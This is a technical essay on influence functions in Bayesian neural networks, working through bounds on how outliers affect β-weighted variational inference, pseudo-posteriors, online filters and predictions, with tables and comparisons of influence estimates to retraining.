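Ordinary variational inference does worse on this example than a single weight does. A normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 puts 2.3% of its mass below zero, and those weights confidently predict the wrong label at large x. The average pull is therefore about 0.023x, or 23 at x = 1,000, even though the label is correct. Futami and colleagues say that the influence may diverge, but it does diverge, because a normal distribution always puts some mass on the wrong side of zero.

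The Student-t loss shows even more clearly that taking the limit and averaging over w cannot always be swapped. For each w, the pull tends to −1/w, which has no finite average over a Gaussian. But the average pull at a given x is finite, and for a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 it tends to about −1.01.

For tanh units, averaging over the weights makes the table's "bounded" entry correct along directions such as (t, −t), but the limit is again not zero. With two inputs, a single set of weights can keep a unit's total input constant while the example moves to infinity along (t, −t), which gives an unbounded pull. If the two incoming weights instead have independent normal distributions with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, most draws saturate the unit at large t, and the rest lie in a band whose width shrinks like 1/t. When the outer weight and the output bias have means 1.5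 and 2, and y is 4, the average pull on the first incoming weight under ordinary variational inference tends to about 17. With every weight fixed at its mean and b = 1, the pull is 540 at t = 1,000 and keeps growing.

### The influence on biases

Futami and colleagues remark that the influence on biases is always bounded, but the pull on the one-unit network's biases was unbounded under squared error. Their own appendix leads to the same result. It gives the gradient of the log-likelihood in regression as proportional to

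(y − f(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂θ

and the derivative of a linear model with respect to its bias as 1, which leaves a pull of y − f(x). Averaging over q does not help, because the result is y minus the mean prediction, which has no limit as y grows.

β-weighting does bound the pull on the output bias. The size of r · exp(−βr²/2) never exceeds 1/√(βe), which is about 1.9 at β = 0.1. In a network with one hidden layer, the pull on a hidden unit's bias is at most this number times the size of the unit's outgoing weight, for every x and y. To turn these limits into a bound on the influence, we still need to bound the gradients of the other weights, because the inverse Hessian can pass their pulls on to the biases.

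### The pull on one output weight, calculated exactly

The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Futami and colleagues, shows how posterior spread affects the influence of a distant example near the fitted line. With a single set of weights, no weighting of the residual can control that influence.

Let v be an output weight with posterior N(m, s²), let h be the activation of its hidden unit, and let the noise have scale 1. We treat h as fixed for now and leave out the other output weights. The mean prediction is mh, and we write c = y − mh for the distance of the target from it. Over draws of v, the residual y − vh is normal with mean c and standard deviation sh. The average of exp(−βr²/2) over this distribution is

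(1 + βs²h²)^(−1/2) · exp(−βc² / (2(1 + βs²h²)))

We divide by β and differentiate with respect to m, remembering that c falls by h for each unit of m. The average pull is

h · c · (1 + βs²h²)^(−3/2) · exp(−βc² / (2(1 + βs²h²)))

apart from a constant factor of (1+β)(2π)^(−β/2), which is 1.003 at β = 0.1. Setting s = 0 returns the pull for a single weight, hc · exp(−βc²/2).

For a given h, the pull is largest when c² = (1 + βs²h²)/β, where it equals

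e^(−1/2) · h / (√β · (1 + βs²h²))

This in turn is largest at h = 1/(s√β), so the maximum over all h and c is

e^(−1/2) / (2βs)

or about 30 at β = s = 0.1. The worst example then has an activation of 31.6 and a target 4.5 away from the mean prediction.

The table gives the pull at β = 0.1 for an example whose target stays one unit above the mean prediction. The last row gives the largest pull across all targets.

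| Activation h | Single weight, s = 0 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 95 | 83 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 951 | 27 | 0.03 |
| Largest over all h and c | unbounded | 303 | 30 |

At h = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 100. A target one unit above the mean prediction is more than 10 units from the predictions of about 92% of the draws of v, and the weighting nearly eliminates the example for those draws. The few draws with small residuals lie on both sides of the target, so their pulls nearly cancel. Under squared error, the average pull is hc for every s, so posterior spread protects the mean only when the loss discounts large residuals.

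The other output weights add spread to the prediction, which can only lower the maximum. The bound holds for every activation h, so it also holds after averaging over the hidden weights. The pull on the standard deviation s has a similar bound, 0.385/(βs), or about 38 at β = s = 0.1. But the calculation covers only the last layer, because changing a hidden weight changes h.

The bound disappears as s goes to zero. Giordano and colleagues describe using the single most probable set of weights as variational inference with point masses, and the diagonal ridge returns for a point mass. A posterior that is too narrow also weakens the bound. When weights are correlated at 0.99, mean-field inference makes the bound about seven times looser than the true standard deviation would.

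More data also raises the largest pull. The posterior standard deviation s is about 0.1 with 100 examples of unit activation and 0.01 with 10,000, so the largest pull rises from about 30 to about 300. But with more data, each example has less effect on the fit. For one Gaussian weight, the Hessian entry for the mean is exactly 1/s² at the optimum. If the residuals are symmetric, so that the mean and standard deviation do not interact, adding one example shifts the mean by s² times its pull, to first order. The largest shift is therefore about 0.3s/β, which is three posterior standard deviations at β = 0.1, however many examples there are.

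### A looser bound for every layer

A result from a different field extends the bound to the hidden layers. To protect classifiers against small malicious changes to an input, researchers often average the classifier's output over Gaussian noise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that if a function has values between 0 and 1, its average over standard normal noise has a slope of at most √(2/π), or about 0.80. *GREAT Score* (2023) gives the limit for noise with standard deviation σ, which is about 0.80/σ.

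These papers add the noise to the input, but the lemma holds for any function of a Gaussian variable, so it also applies to the weights, which are Gaussian under a mean-field posterior. The quantity exp(−βr²/2) lies between 0 and 1 for every x, every y and every set of weights. Its average over the posterior therefore has a slope of at most 0.80/s with respect to the posterior mean of any weight with standard deviation s, and dividing by β bounds the pull by 0.80/(βs). At β = s = 0.1 the bound is 80, while the exact maximum for an output weight is 30.

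The same reasoning limits the pull on the standard deviations to about 0.48/(βs). It also works for classification, where p^β and the correction term are both bounded. So if the noise scale is fixed and H is invertible, β-weighted variational inference has bounded influence over all pairs (x, y) in a ReLU network of any depth. This is stronger than the result in Futami and colleagues' table, where x and y go to infinity separately, and it does not need the gradient to vanish for any particular weights. The standard deviations cannot be zero at the optimum, because the KL term would then be infinite while the β term stayed finite.

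### The influence on the whole posterior

The means and standard deviations fully describe a mean-field posterior, but the exact pseudo-posterior can have any shape, so its influence function is the rate at which the whole density changes under contamination. According to *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), Ghosh and Basu derived the first influence function for a posterior in 2016, and earlier work had treated only posterior means.

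For the pseudo-posterior of the β-divergence, this function has a simple form. If a share ε of the data moves to z, the logarithm of the density at θ changes at the rate

N · [u_β(z, θ) − average of u_β over the training data]

minus the posterior average of the same expression. No gradient and no inverse Hessian appear in it. Because u_β has a range of about 10 at β = 0.1, the rate is at most about 20N in size for every x, y and θ. The log-likelihood has no such range, and *On Robust Pseudo-Bayes Estimation for the Independent Non-homogeneous Set-up* (2019), which extends the analysis to data that do not all share one distribution, notes that the ordinary posterior has unbounded influence. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) makes the general point that a posterior of this kind inherits its robustness from the loss.

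We can also bound the effect on the means. Giordano and colleagues show that when the log posterior changes slightly, the posterior mean of a weight moves at a rate equal to the covariance between the weight and the change. Adding one example changes the log pseudo-posterior by u_β(z, θ), which has a range of 10 and therefore a standard deviation of at most 5. To first order, the example then shifts the mean by at most five posterior standard deviations of the weight. This bound applies to any weight in any layer, and it is close to the three standard deviations for a single output weight under variational inference.

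*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) uses a narrower definition of robustness for methods that update a posterior as observations arrive. It calls a method outlier-robust if, for any given input, the KL divergence between the posteriors with the original and the corrupted target stays bounded as the target varies. The standard update for linear models with Gaussian noise does not meet this definition, but a weighted version does. Because the input stays fixed, meeting the definition does not rule out unbounded influence over all input-target pairs.

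*Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (2025) tests a related method on data held by seven clients that contribute to one shared posterior. The experiment moves one outlier at one client away from the true mean and measures how far the shared posterior moves. The posterior is not robust to the outlier with the log-likelihood, but the outlier has only a limited effect with losses based on robust divergences.

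## Influence on predictions and predictive distributions

Users see a network's predictions rather than its weights, and a bound on the influence on the weights doesn't determine how much the predictions can change. Some changes to the weights of a ReLU network leave every prediction unchanged, while others barely change predictions near the data but greatly change those far from it.

### From the weights to a prediction

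Let f(x*) be the prediction at a test input x*, and let g(x*) be its gradient with respect to the weights, which is the gradient factor at that input. If contamination at z moves the weights at the rate IF(z), the chain rule gives the rate at which the prediction moves:

influence on f(x*) = g(x*)ᵀ IF(z)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this number is at most the length of g(x*) times the length of IF(z). At a fixed test input, g(x*) is a fixed vector, unless the input is exactly at a point where a unit switches and the gradient doesn't exist. So if the influence on the weights is bounded over some set of contaminating points, so is the influence on the prediction.

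The bound depends on the test input. In the least-squares example with 100 clean points, adding the point (10, 0) lowered the slope from 2 to 1. This lowers the prediction by 0.5 at x* = 0.5 and by 50 at x* = 50. Even a method with bounded influence on the slope has unbounded influence on predictions if we also take the supremum over all test inputs. The same holds for a ReLU network wherever its gradient factor g(x*) grows with distance. To get one bound for every test input, we must also bound g(x*), either by limiting the inputs or through the architecture, as a Layer Norm does in very wide networks.

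The converse can fail, because a weight can move without affecting the prediction in question. Suppose we train the two weights u and v of the network

f(x) = v · max(0, x) + u · max(0, −x)

with squared error, and all the contamination has positive inputs. It has unbounded influence on v, but v plays no part in predictions at negative inputs, so the influence on those predictions is zero. To infer a bound on the weights from bounds on predictions, we need as many test inputs as there are weights, with linearly independent gradient factors. Redundant weights rule this out, since no prediction registers a movement that doubles w and b and halves v. For the same reason, the influence on a prediction doesn't depend on how we write the network, whereas the influence on the weights does.

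### Three ways to score a predictive distribution

With a distribution q over the weights, the network gives a distribution for the target at x* instead of a single number. We can measure how well it predicts an actual target y* in several ways:

- the predictive density, E_q[p(y* | x*, θ)];
- the logarithm of the predictive density, log E_q[p(y* | x*, θ)];
- the average log-likelihood, E_q[log p(y* | x*, θ)], which is never larger than the logarithm of the predictive density.

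The influence on each one is its derivative with respect to the means and standard deviations in q, multiplied by the influence on those parameters. These derivatives differ greatly. The table gives the derivatives with respect to the mean of w for the line f = wx with unit noise, where w has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1.

| Test pair (x*, y*) | Average log-likelihood | Log predictive density | Predictive density |
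|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| (10, 22) | 20 | 10 | 1.04 |
| (100, 202) | 200 | 1.98 | 0.08 |
| (100, 0) | −20,000 | −198 | practically 0 |

The average log-likelihood is by far the most sensitive at distant inputs, because it averages the squared errors of the individual draws of w. The predictive density is the least sensitive. With unit noise it never exceeds 0.399, so by the lemma that bounded the pull on hidden layers, its derivative with respect to the mean of any weight with standard deviation s is at most 0.80 × 0.399/s, or about 0.32/s, in size. A similar bound holds for the standard deviations. These bounds apply to every test pair and to networks of any depth, so if the influence on q is bounded, the influence on the predictive density is bounded uniformly over all test inputs.

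That guarantee is limited because the density can change very little even when the predictive mean moves. In this example, the predictions at x* = 1,000 have a standard deviation of about 100, so moving the predictive mean there by 10 changes the density at any one target by at most about 0.00024.

### Moving one training example to infinity

Futami and colleagues derive the chain rule for the predictive density and call the result difficult to analyse, so they study the influence on predictions numerically, plotting it for the average log-likelihood of a test point. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units each, using ordinary variational inference and the β version with β = 0.1.

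For regression they used the powerplant data, which have four input features. They picked a training example at random, moved its first feature from very large negative to very large positive values, and computed the example's influence on one random test point. They then did the same with its target. To avoid inverting the Hessian, they solved a quadratic minimisation problem whose solution is the product of the inverse Hessian and the test point's gradient.

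With ordinary variational inference, the influence grew without limit as the feature moved outwards in ReLU networks, and as the target moved in both ReLU and tanh networks. The β version kept the influence bounded in every case, including one in which the feature and the target increased together. That case is the closest to the diagonal ridge, although an example stays on the ridge only if its target increases at the same rate as the network's prediction.

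The shapes of these curves are more informative than their heights, because the heights depend on the test point. For example, if the network predicts a test target exactly, a small change in the prediction has no first-order effect on the Gaussian log-likelihood. The plots also cover only one training example and one test point, so they illustrate boundedness but do not establish it for other pairs.

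With tanh units, the influence of a distant feature did not fade to zero even under the β version. Futami and colleagues suggest that this is because the first hidden layer outputs values near −1 and 1, which are ordinary inputs to the next layer, so the robust loss doesn't downweight the example much. They describe this as a difference from their analysis of the weights, but influence on the weights can also be bounded without going to zero, as it is in the one-unit tanh network. As x goes to infinity with the target fixed at 2, the prediction tends to 3.5 and the residual to −1.5. At β = 0.1, the weight on the example then tends to 0.89 and the pull on the outer weight to −1.34, compared with −1.5 under squared error.

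The classification experiment varied the third of 14 features in the eeg data. With ReLU units, the influence was again unbounded under ordinary variational inference and bounded under the β version. With tanh units, the influence was bounded under both methods and levelled off at a smaller value under the β version.

They also estimated the effect of wrong labels. For each training example, they used the influence function to predict how much flipping its label would change the average log-likelihood of the test data, then averaged these predictions over the training examples. Doing this by retraining would require training a new network for each example.

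| Hidden units | Ordinary variational inference | β = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −0.00165 | −0.0000329 | 50 |
| Tanh | −0.0023 | −0.000349 | 6.6 |

If the effects of 100 flips added up, the typical probability that the ReLU network gives to a correct label would fall by about 15% under ordinary variational inference and by 0.3% under the β version. These figures are averages over the training examples, so a few very harmful flips could go unnoticed, and helpful flips can offset harmful ones.

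A first-order estimate may also understate the damage. With many examples, ordinary variational inference nearly maximises the average log-likelihood of the training data, and the average log-likelihood of the test data should reach its maximum at nearly the same parameters. Near a maximum the slope is almost zero, so most of the loss from a shift comes from the squared term, which the influence function omits.

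### Two definitions of posterior influence

We can also measure influence by how far the whole posterior moves, which doesn't require choosing a test point. Researchers use the name "posterior influence function" for two different measures of this.

*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* uses the derivative from the previous section, which is the rate at which the posterior density at each θ changes under contamination. A posterior is "uniformly B-robust" if this derivative is bounded over all contaminating points and all θ.

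The other definition comes from Bayesian filtering. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior with the original observation to the posterior with the corrupted observation. It measures the effect of corrupting a whole observation, so it isn't a derivative.

A Gaussian mean shows how they differ. Let the prior for the mean θ be N(0, 1), and let the only observation have unit noise. If the observation is 0, the posterior is N(0, 1/2), and if somebody changes it to y, the posterior becomes N(y/2, 1/2). For two normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance:

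(y/2)² / (2 × 1/2) = y²/4

This divergence has no upper limit, so the ordinary posterior isn't robust under the divergence definition. With n observations instead of one, the divergence is y²/(2(n + 1)), which shrinks as n grows but is still unbounded in y.

If only a share ε of the observation's weight moves from 0 to y, the posterior is N(εy/2, 1/2). The derivative of its density at θ with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0, is θ · y times the original density. The maximum absolute value of this derivative over θ is 0.242|y|, which is also unbounded but grows linearly. The divergence for this partial change is ε²y²/4, whose derivative at ε = 0 is zero for every y. Because this derivative cannot distinguish between values of y, users of the divergence replace a whole observation.

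### When posterior influence is bounded

*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* treats posteriors of the form

prior × exp(−sum of losses)

which include the ordinary posterior and the β pseudo-posterior. Its main robustness theorem requires the loss to be bounded below, its gradient with respect to θ to be bounded over all data points and all θ, and the prior density to be bounded. In addition, either the loss must be convex in θ and grow without limit, or the prior must have a finite mean and a density that falls at least as fast as 1/|θ|. The posterior is then uniformly B-robust. Huber's loss for a Gaussian mean qualifies. A converse result shows that a convex loss whose gradient diverges with the data, such as squared error, gives a posterior that is not uniformly B-robust.

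A ReLU network with β-weighting doesn't satisfy the condition on the gradient, because the derivative with respect to an inner weight contains both the outer weight v and the input x. The condition has to hold for all values of v, so bounding x isn't enough. But we don't need the theorem, because the β loss has a bounded range. This limits the rate of change of the log density to about 20N for N examples at β = 0.1. The derivative of the density is therefore at most about 20N times the density's maximum, which is finite under a Gaussian prior.

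In *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026) prove a result that also relies on a bounded loss instead of a bounded gradient. They infer the model's parameters together with the share of contaminated data, using the Hölder divergence, a family that includes the β-divergence. The posterior influence is uniformly bounded if the model's density has a common upper limit, the posterior density is bounded, and one function in the divergence has a bounded slope.

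For a network of any depth with Gaussian noise of fixed scale, the conditional density meets the first of these conditions because it is bounded above. If the noise scale can shrink to zero, this bound disappears and the theorem no longer applies. The member of the family closest to the γ-divergence violates the slope condition, and it can't identify the contaminated share in any case.

*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* points out that bounded influence on the density at every θ doesn't by itself bound the influence on the posterior mean. Suppose contamination at y moved posterior probability from near zero to near y, at a rate of 0.01. The density at any θ would change only slightly, but the mean would move at a rate of 0.01y. To rule this out, the paper again assumes a bounded gradient and requires a prior with finite variance. For posterior quantiles, a prior with a finite mean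 is enough.

The predictive mean at x* is the posterior mean of f(x*), so the covariance formula applies to it as it does to the posterior mean of a weight. For the β pseudo-posterior at β = 0.1, the formula limited the shift in a weight's posterior mean to five posterior standard deviations. To first order, one added example therefore shifts the predictive mean at x* by at most five posterior standard deviations of f(x*). This bound holds for every contaminating pair and every test input, but the shift can still be large in absolute terms where the posterior standard deviation of f(x*) is large.

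### Networks trained one example at a time

The divergence definition suits online learning, where a method updates its posterior as each observation arrives. The Kalman filter is the standard method for this in a linear model with Gaussian noise. Two earlier results, Theorems 4.4 and 4.5 of Gerardo Duran-Martin's 2025 thesis, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, show that this filter isn't outlier-robust but that a weighted version, called WoLF, is.

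WoLF raises the likelihood of each observation to a power W², which falls as the prediction error grows. Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, state the conditions for linear models with Gaussian noise: both W and W² times the squared length of the observation must be bounded. They use a weight that, for unit noise and a prediction error r, is

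W² = 1 / (1 + r²/c²)

where c sets how quickly the discount begins. The table applies it with c = 1 to the Gaussian mean, again changing the single observation from 0 to y.

| Corrupted value y | Divergence, ordinary posterior | Divergence, WoLF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.097 |

WoLF gives an extreme value of y almost no weight, but the divergence doesn't return to zero because the filter can't recover the information in the true value that y replaced. The posterior stays close to the prior N(0, 1), whereas the true value had narrowed it to N(0, 1/2).

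A neural network is not linear in its weights, so these guarantees do not carry over directly. The extended Kalman filter deals with this by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current mean weights. We can then repeat the calculation for one update. Let Σ be the current covariance of the weights, g the gradient factor at the new input, and k = gᵀΣg the variance of the prediction due to uncertainty about the weights. With unit noise, WoLF moves the mean weights by

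Σg · r / (k + 1 + r²/c²)

The ordinary filter has no r²/c² in the denominator, so its step grows in proportion to r. The WoLF step is largest at r = c√(k + 1). No weight or prediction of the linear approximation moves by more than c/2 times its pre-update standard deviation. This limit is the same for every target and input, including inputs where the gradient factor of a ReLU network is very large.

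The divergence itself is bounded only for each fixed input. As the corrupted target goes to infinity, the example loses its weight, and the divergence from a posterior that gave the original target full weight tends to

½ · [log(1 + k) − k/(1 + k)]

This gives 0.097 when k = 1, as in the table, and 6.4 when k is a million. For a ReLU network, k generally grows as the square of the distance, so the divergence has no upper limit over all inputs.

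For a network, this argument bounds the effect of one example on one step of an approximate posterior, but not on the network at the end of training. After an outlier, the filter linearises at slightly different weights, other units may switch on, and later examples produce different updates. Proving a bound for the whole run would require showing that these differences don't grow.

Yiu and colleagues found a different kind of failure in a model that switches between regimes, each with its own linear model, and can create new regimes. WoLF bounds an observation's influence on the parameters if we know which regime produced each observation. But the model also has to infer the regimes, and the more extreme an observation is, the higher the probability it assigns to a new regime. They prove that an observation can therefore have unbounded influence on the joint posterior for the regimes and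 parameters. They address this by inferring the regime from a batch of observations, which delays the detection of real changes.

### Influence and predictive accuracy

Bounded influence limits how far contamination can move a fit from the one that clean data would have produced, so it can help accuracy only if the clean fit is good. For example, a network that always predicts zero has an influence function of zero everywhere but is useless as a predictor.

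For a regression network whose clean fit equals the true function, we can work out the cost of contamination when the share ε is small. The average squared test error rises by approximately

ε² × average over test inputs of (influence on f(x*))²

The increase in squared error has no linear term in ε because noise in the test targets averages out. If the influence on predictions never exceeds 3 in size, 1% contamination adds at most about 0.0009 to the squared error. Under unit noise, that is less than a thousandth of the error that remains with perfect weights. If the influence is unbounded, the same contamination share can increase the error far more, but only if the contamination lies where the influence is large.

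A bounded-influence method can also be wrong on clean data. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* applies Huber's clipping to the rate of an exponential distribution, which is skewed. Clipping removes part of the long right tail and nothing from the left, so the posterior concentrates on a rate that is too high, however much data we collect. With a true rate of 1 and a cut-off of 1.345, it concentrates at about 1.15. Subtracting the clipped score's average under the model removes this bias, and the correction term in the β-divergence has the same purpose. The correction relies on the assumed noise distribution, so a network trained with a Gaussian β loss can still be biased if the real noise is skewed.

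Fujisawa and colleagues treat influence and accuracy separately. Their bound on the posterior influence makes no assumption about where the outliers lie. To show that the fitted parameters stay close to the true ones, they need a second theorem, in which the error depends on how much the outliers overlap with data that are probable under the model. Outliers that resemble genuine data can therefore shift the fit considerably even though the posterior influence is bounded.

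Experiments don't yet isolate the contribution of bounded influence either. Yiu and colleagues report forecasting errors up to 67% lower than those of competing online methods, but their method also infers regimes in batches. It is still unknown how much accuracy a bounded influence function gains for a trained ReLU network, beyond the small-share approximation.

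## When the influence function describes a real network

The influence function is a derivative, so a bound on it applies to a trained network only if that derivative describes how training responds to a change in the data. The formula −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂) rests on three assumptions: the fitted weights are the only minimum of the average loss in their neighbourhood, the Hessian there is invertible, and training has run until the average gradient is zero. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights can meet all three. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually don't, because their Hessians are often singular or have negative eigenvalues and their developers rarely train them to convergence.

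### Flat directions

Some of a network's symmetries don't cause problems for the influence function. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights gives a second minimum with the same predictions, but it lies some distance from the first and doesn't affect the curvature at either. Rescaling w, b and v in the one-unit network does affect the curvature, because it makes the loss flat in one direction.

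Having fewer examples than weights creates more flat directions. When a network fits n examples exactly under squared error, the Hessian is the average of g_i g_iᵀ, where g_i is the gradient factor of example i. Each example therefore adds curvature in only one direction. A network with d weights has at least d − n flat directions, so most directions are flat in a heavily overparameterised network.

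When some directions are only nearly flat, the inverse still exists but is very large. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), which studies simpler models than deep networks, shows that an example changes the estimate most when it pulls along these directions. If the curvature in some direction is 0.0001, a pull of 1 gives an influence of 10,000.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.001, the influence in this example falls from 10,000 to about 909. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses damping for a small overparameterised network whose Hessian has no inverse, and computes the influence for several values of λ. If the Hessian has no negative curvature, the damped influence is never longer than the loss gradient divided by λ, so a bounded gradient still gives bounded influence,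 although the size of the bound depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

### Unique predictions from weights that are not unique

Ghosh and Jana deal with the missing inverse by treating weights and predictions separately. They show that if the data follow the model, a single regression function minimises the β-loss, while its weights are unique only up to the network's symmetries. The influence on the weights is their pseudo-inverse formula plus any vector along which the weights can move without changing the training predictions to first order. Setting this vector to zero gives the smallest change in the weights.

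The influence on a prediction is still unique if the gradient factor at the test input is a weighted sum of the training gradients. The undetermined vector is perpendicular to every training gradient, so it is also perpendicular to any such sum and can't affect the prediction. Ghosh and Jana call the set of inputs with this property the admissible domain.

Take the network f(x) = 2 + 1.5 · max(0, 1 + x) again. Its gradient factor, in the order (w, b, v, a), is

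- (1.5x, 1.5, 1 + x, 1) for x above −1
- (0, 0, 0, 1) for x below −1.

If the training inputs include at least two different values above −1 and one below, the gradients span three of the four dimensions. The missing direction, (1, 1, −1.5, 0), is the rescaling direction. Every input except the switching point is then admissible, so contamination has a unique influence on the prediction at each of these inputs, although its influence on w, b and v isn't unique.

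If all the training inputs lie above −1, the gradients span only two dimensions, and (0, 0, 0, 1) is not a linear combination of them. The data determine the sloping line but not where it ends, so the influence on predictions below −1 isn't unique.

Outside the admissible domain, Ghosh and Jana add an unknown number to the influence on the prediction and state that it doesn't depend on the corrupted target, which would keep the influence bounded. However, the equation that defines the influence doesn't guarantee this, because it allows a different number for each target. The statement holds if we always choose the solution by a fixed rule, such as the shortest movement.

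When a network has more weights than training examples, the gradient factor at a new input generally lies partly outside the span, so the result on unique predictions covers the training inputs and few others.

Contamination at an inadmissible input can make the influence infinite even for an ordinary point. Suppose all the training inputs lie below −1 and their targets are 2. The network predicts 5 at x = 1, and we add the example (1, 8) with a tiny weight ε. Changing v alters the prediction at 1 without affecting any training prediction, so for every ε above zero, the average loss is lowest when the prediction at 1 is exactly 8. The prediction therefore jumps from 5 to 8 however small ε is, and the derivative at ε = 0 doesn't exist. The β-loss gives the same jump because it is also lowest when the residual is zero.

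### A network that can fit every point

A ReLU network needs only three spare hidden units to fit one more example. They can form a spike of height k at any input p:

(k/δ) · [max(0, x − p + δ) − 2 · max(0, x − p) + max(0, x − p − δ)]

This expression equals k at x = p and zero at any distance of δ or more from p. If δ is smaller than the distance to the nearest other training input, the spike changes only the training prediction at p.

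When we train such a network with the β-loss and a fixed noise scale σ, the loss is, apart from constants, minus the sum of exp(−βr_i²/2σ²) over the examples. Each term is largest at r_i = 0, so the loss is lowest when the network fits every example exactly, including the outlier. If we move the outlier's target from 100 to a million, the global minimum's prediction for that example moves by the same amount. A redescending residual factor removes the pull of an outlier that is far from the current prediction, but the loss is still lowest when the network fits that outlier exactly.

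Estimating σ makes this worse, because an exact fit pushes σ down to the lower limit that Ghosh and Jana impose. Any residual much larger than that limit then counts as an outlier.

Training that starts near the clean fit may behave differently. Suppose the network already fits the clean data, the height k is the only number that training can change, and the outlier's target lies c above the clean prediction. We set σ = 1 and β = 0.1, and use the loss (1 − exp(−βr²/2))/β plus a penalty of 0.001 · k²/2. The table compares the height that gradient descent reaches, taking small steps from k = 0, to the height that gives the lowest loss.

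| Distance c of the target from the clean prediction | Height after training from k = 0 | Height with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 20.0 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 99.9 |
| 200 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At c = 20 the network stays at the clean fit, although a solution with much lower loss exists. At c = 5 and c = 10 it fits the outlier almost exactly, because no clean example constrains the prediction at that input and even a small gradient from the outlier is enough to move it. The β-loss therefore protects this network from gross errors but not from moderate ones.

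Ignoring the outlier adds at most 10 to the loss, and the penalty for fitting it reaches 10 at c ≈ 141, so for larger c the lowest loss comes from ignoring it. Without a penalty, fitting the outlier gives the lowest loss for every c. The clean fit is then not strictly a minimum, because the gradient never quite reaches zero, but training would barely move away from it. At c = 20, a million steps with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise k by about 0.0004.

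These results don't contradict the theorem on bounded influence, which applies when only a small share ε of the distribution of targets at one training input is corrupted. The other 1 − ε limits how far the prediction moves, even in a network that can set each training prediction independently. In a real data set, an input usually occurs only once, so corrupting its target replaces all the information at that input, and the corrupted share is 1.

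Ghosh and Jana's convergence theorem shows that the loss never rises from one round of their algorithm to the next, and that any limit is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The clean fit and the fit through the outlier can both be stationary points, so the theorem doesn't determine which solution training reaches. Bounded influence is therefore a property of one local solution. If we train with squared error until the network fits the outlier, then switch to the β-loss, the outlier has a residual of zero and keeps its full weight.

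### Early comparisons with retraining

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They used them to estimate what would happen if a training example were absent. Removing one of n examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the estimated change in the loss on a test point is

(1/n) · ∇ℓ(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

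We can check this estimate by removing the example, retraining and measuring the test loss. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) describes Koh and Liang's convolutional network, which had only 2,600 weights, as one of the few deep networks for which anyone had shown that the estimates work.

Basu and colleagues began with networks small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed. They trained on the Iris flower data, removed examples one at a time, and resumed training from the fitted weights. They compared the ranking of examples by estimated influence with the ranking by actual effect using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

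For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.508 even with damping. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, which makes a linear approximation less accurate.

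For larger networks, Basu and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian and retrained for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows Pearson correlations, which measure how close the relationship is to a straight line, for the 40 examples with the highest estimated influence. The data are MNIST images of handwritten digits.

| Network | Highest-loss test point, weight decay | Median-loss test point, weight decay | Highest-loss test point, no weight decay |
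|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Weight decay didn't always help. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss test point was 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without it.

The kinks of the ReLU do not seem to be the main problem. Basu and colleagues obtained accurate influence estimates for some ReLU networks, and accuracy fell with depth for both ReLU and tanh networks. They note that the points where a ReLU network has no derivative occupy zero volume, but they leave open whether the number of linear pieces affects the estimates.

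On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, both correlations were below 0.15 for each of two test points. Retraining was unreliable at this scale. Training the original network for two more epochs, without removing any images, lowered the loss on one test point by 0.679, and a change that large can easily hide the effect of a single image.

### What the estimates approximate

In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

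- The warm-start gap arises because retraining from the initial weights can reach a different minimum from retraining from the fitted weights.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the fitted weights.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, so that retraining changes the network even if the data stay the same.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response by a straight line.
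- The solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

They trained each network on the full data, then trained it 20 more times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen example. The networks included ReLU networks with two hidden layers for regression and image classification, convolutional networks, and small language models. Across all the tasks, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. The other two were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

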